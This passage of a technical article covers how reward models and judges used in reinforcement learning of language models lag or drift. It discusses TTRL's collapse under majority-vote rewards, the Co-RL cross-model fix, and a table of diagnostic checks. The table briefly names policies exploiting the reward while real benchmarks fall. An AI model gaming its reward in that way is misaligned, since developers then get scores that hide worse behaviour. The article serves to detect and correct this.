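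Removing the option to reject an update lowered role-play performance by 1.8 points, so an evaluator can change too readily even when a review is due. A developer can also reject updates to an ordinary reward model, by keeping the old model unless the refit does better on current, independently labelled pairs. The reviews added only about 6% to training time. Li and colleagues did not compare review intervals, and they left the idea of triggering a review after accumulated failures to future work.

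### A judge that drifts with the policy

Fast updates alone do not make an evaluator ideal. Some methods for training without labels update the evaluator almost instantly, because they calculate the reward from the policy's own current answers. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used three of these methods as baselines on mathematics problems. TTRL treats the policy's most common answer as correct and rewards agreement with it. Intuitor and RENT reward the policy's confidence in its choice of each token.

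TTRL works at first, and in the main comparison it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 58.6% to 74.4%. Later in training, its performance collapsed as the majority answers became less accurate, and it ended about 22 points below Yang and colleagues' own method. With RENT and Intuitor, the differences between rewards shrank and the answers grew excessively long. TTRL's failure would not have shown in its reward, because agreement is perfect when every answer contains the same mistake.

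Yang and colleagues explain the collapse with a simple model. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a given problem correctly, and treat all wrong answers as one. Under TTRL,

$$\dot p = \eta\,p(1-p)\,G(p)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G(p)$ is positive when $p$ exceeds one half and negative when it is below. A policy that starts at 0.6 moves towards always being right, and one that starts at 0.4 towards always being wrong. With $p = 0.4$ and 11 sampled answers, the majority is already wrong about 75% of the time, and each update makes it wrong more often.

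In terms of Borkar's theorem, the reward is always at its best response, so there is no lag to remove. The reduced equation itself leads to the wrong answer, whatever the speed ratio. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with self-generated labels, updating the scoring layer at every step made summaries worse, which may be a milder case of the same problem.

Co-RL bases each model's reward on the majority vote of another model trained alongside it. In the simplified analysis, both models converge to the right answer if their initial probabilities of giving it add up to more than 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 are enough, but 0.4 and 0.3 lead both models to the wrong answer. A second model therefore helps when it makes different mistakes. Models from different families agreed on 68% of their majority votes at the end of training, compared with 80% for models from the same family, and they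 improved more. If both models are wrong, however, only outside evidence can correct them.

A developer needs two sets of human-labelled pairs, neither used for training, to tell whether a reward model is drifting or lagging. One set stays fixed throughout the run, and the other comes from the current policy. If accuracy falls only on the current pairs, the reward model is lagging, and a refit on fresh labels should help. If accuracy also falls on the fixed pairs, the reward model itself has got worse and is drifting. With 500 fixed pairs, the margin of error is about 4 points, so a drop from 75% to 68% would be a clear warning. Slowing the reward model's updates would then only delay the damage, so the developer should restore an earlier version and add outside labels.

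### Symptoms, checks and responses

| Symptom | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while an outside benchmark falls | Refit a copy of the reward model on fresh labels and test it on current answers, including the highest-scoring ones | If accuracy recovers, refit sooner. If not, improve the labels or penalise the exploits directly |
| Reward and benchmark fall together | Train a copy of the policy on the same reward model with a different update rule | If the copy is stable, keep the refit schedule and change the update rule |
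| A habit swings from one extreme to the other, further each time | Compare its deviations at the end of successive intervals | Shorten the interval or take smaller reward-model steps |
| A habit returns in the same direction after each refit | Look for comparisons that penalise it in the latest training data | Keep old comparisons, and keep penalties active for longer |
| A habit persists after a refit | Test whether the new reward model scores it lower | If so, restart the policy from an earlier checkpoint. If not, collect labels on that habit |
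| Many groups of answers have identical scores | Compare the answers' wording, ask people to choose between them, and rescore them in another format | Update the evaluator if people see a difference, restore variety if the answers are alike, and drop the prompt if they are equally good |
| The judge agrees more and more with the policy | Test it on fixed and on current human-labelled pairs | If only current accuracy falls, refit. If both fall, restore an earlier judge and add outside labels |
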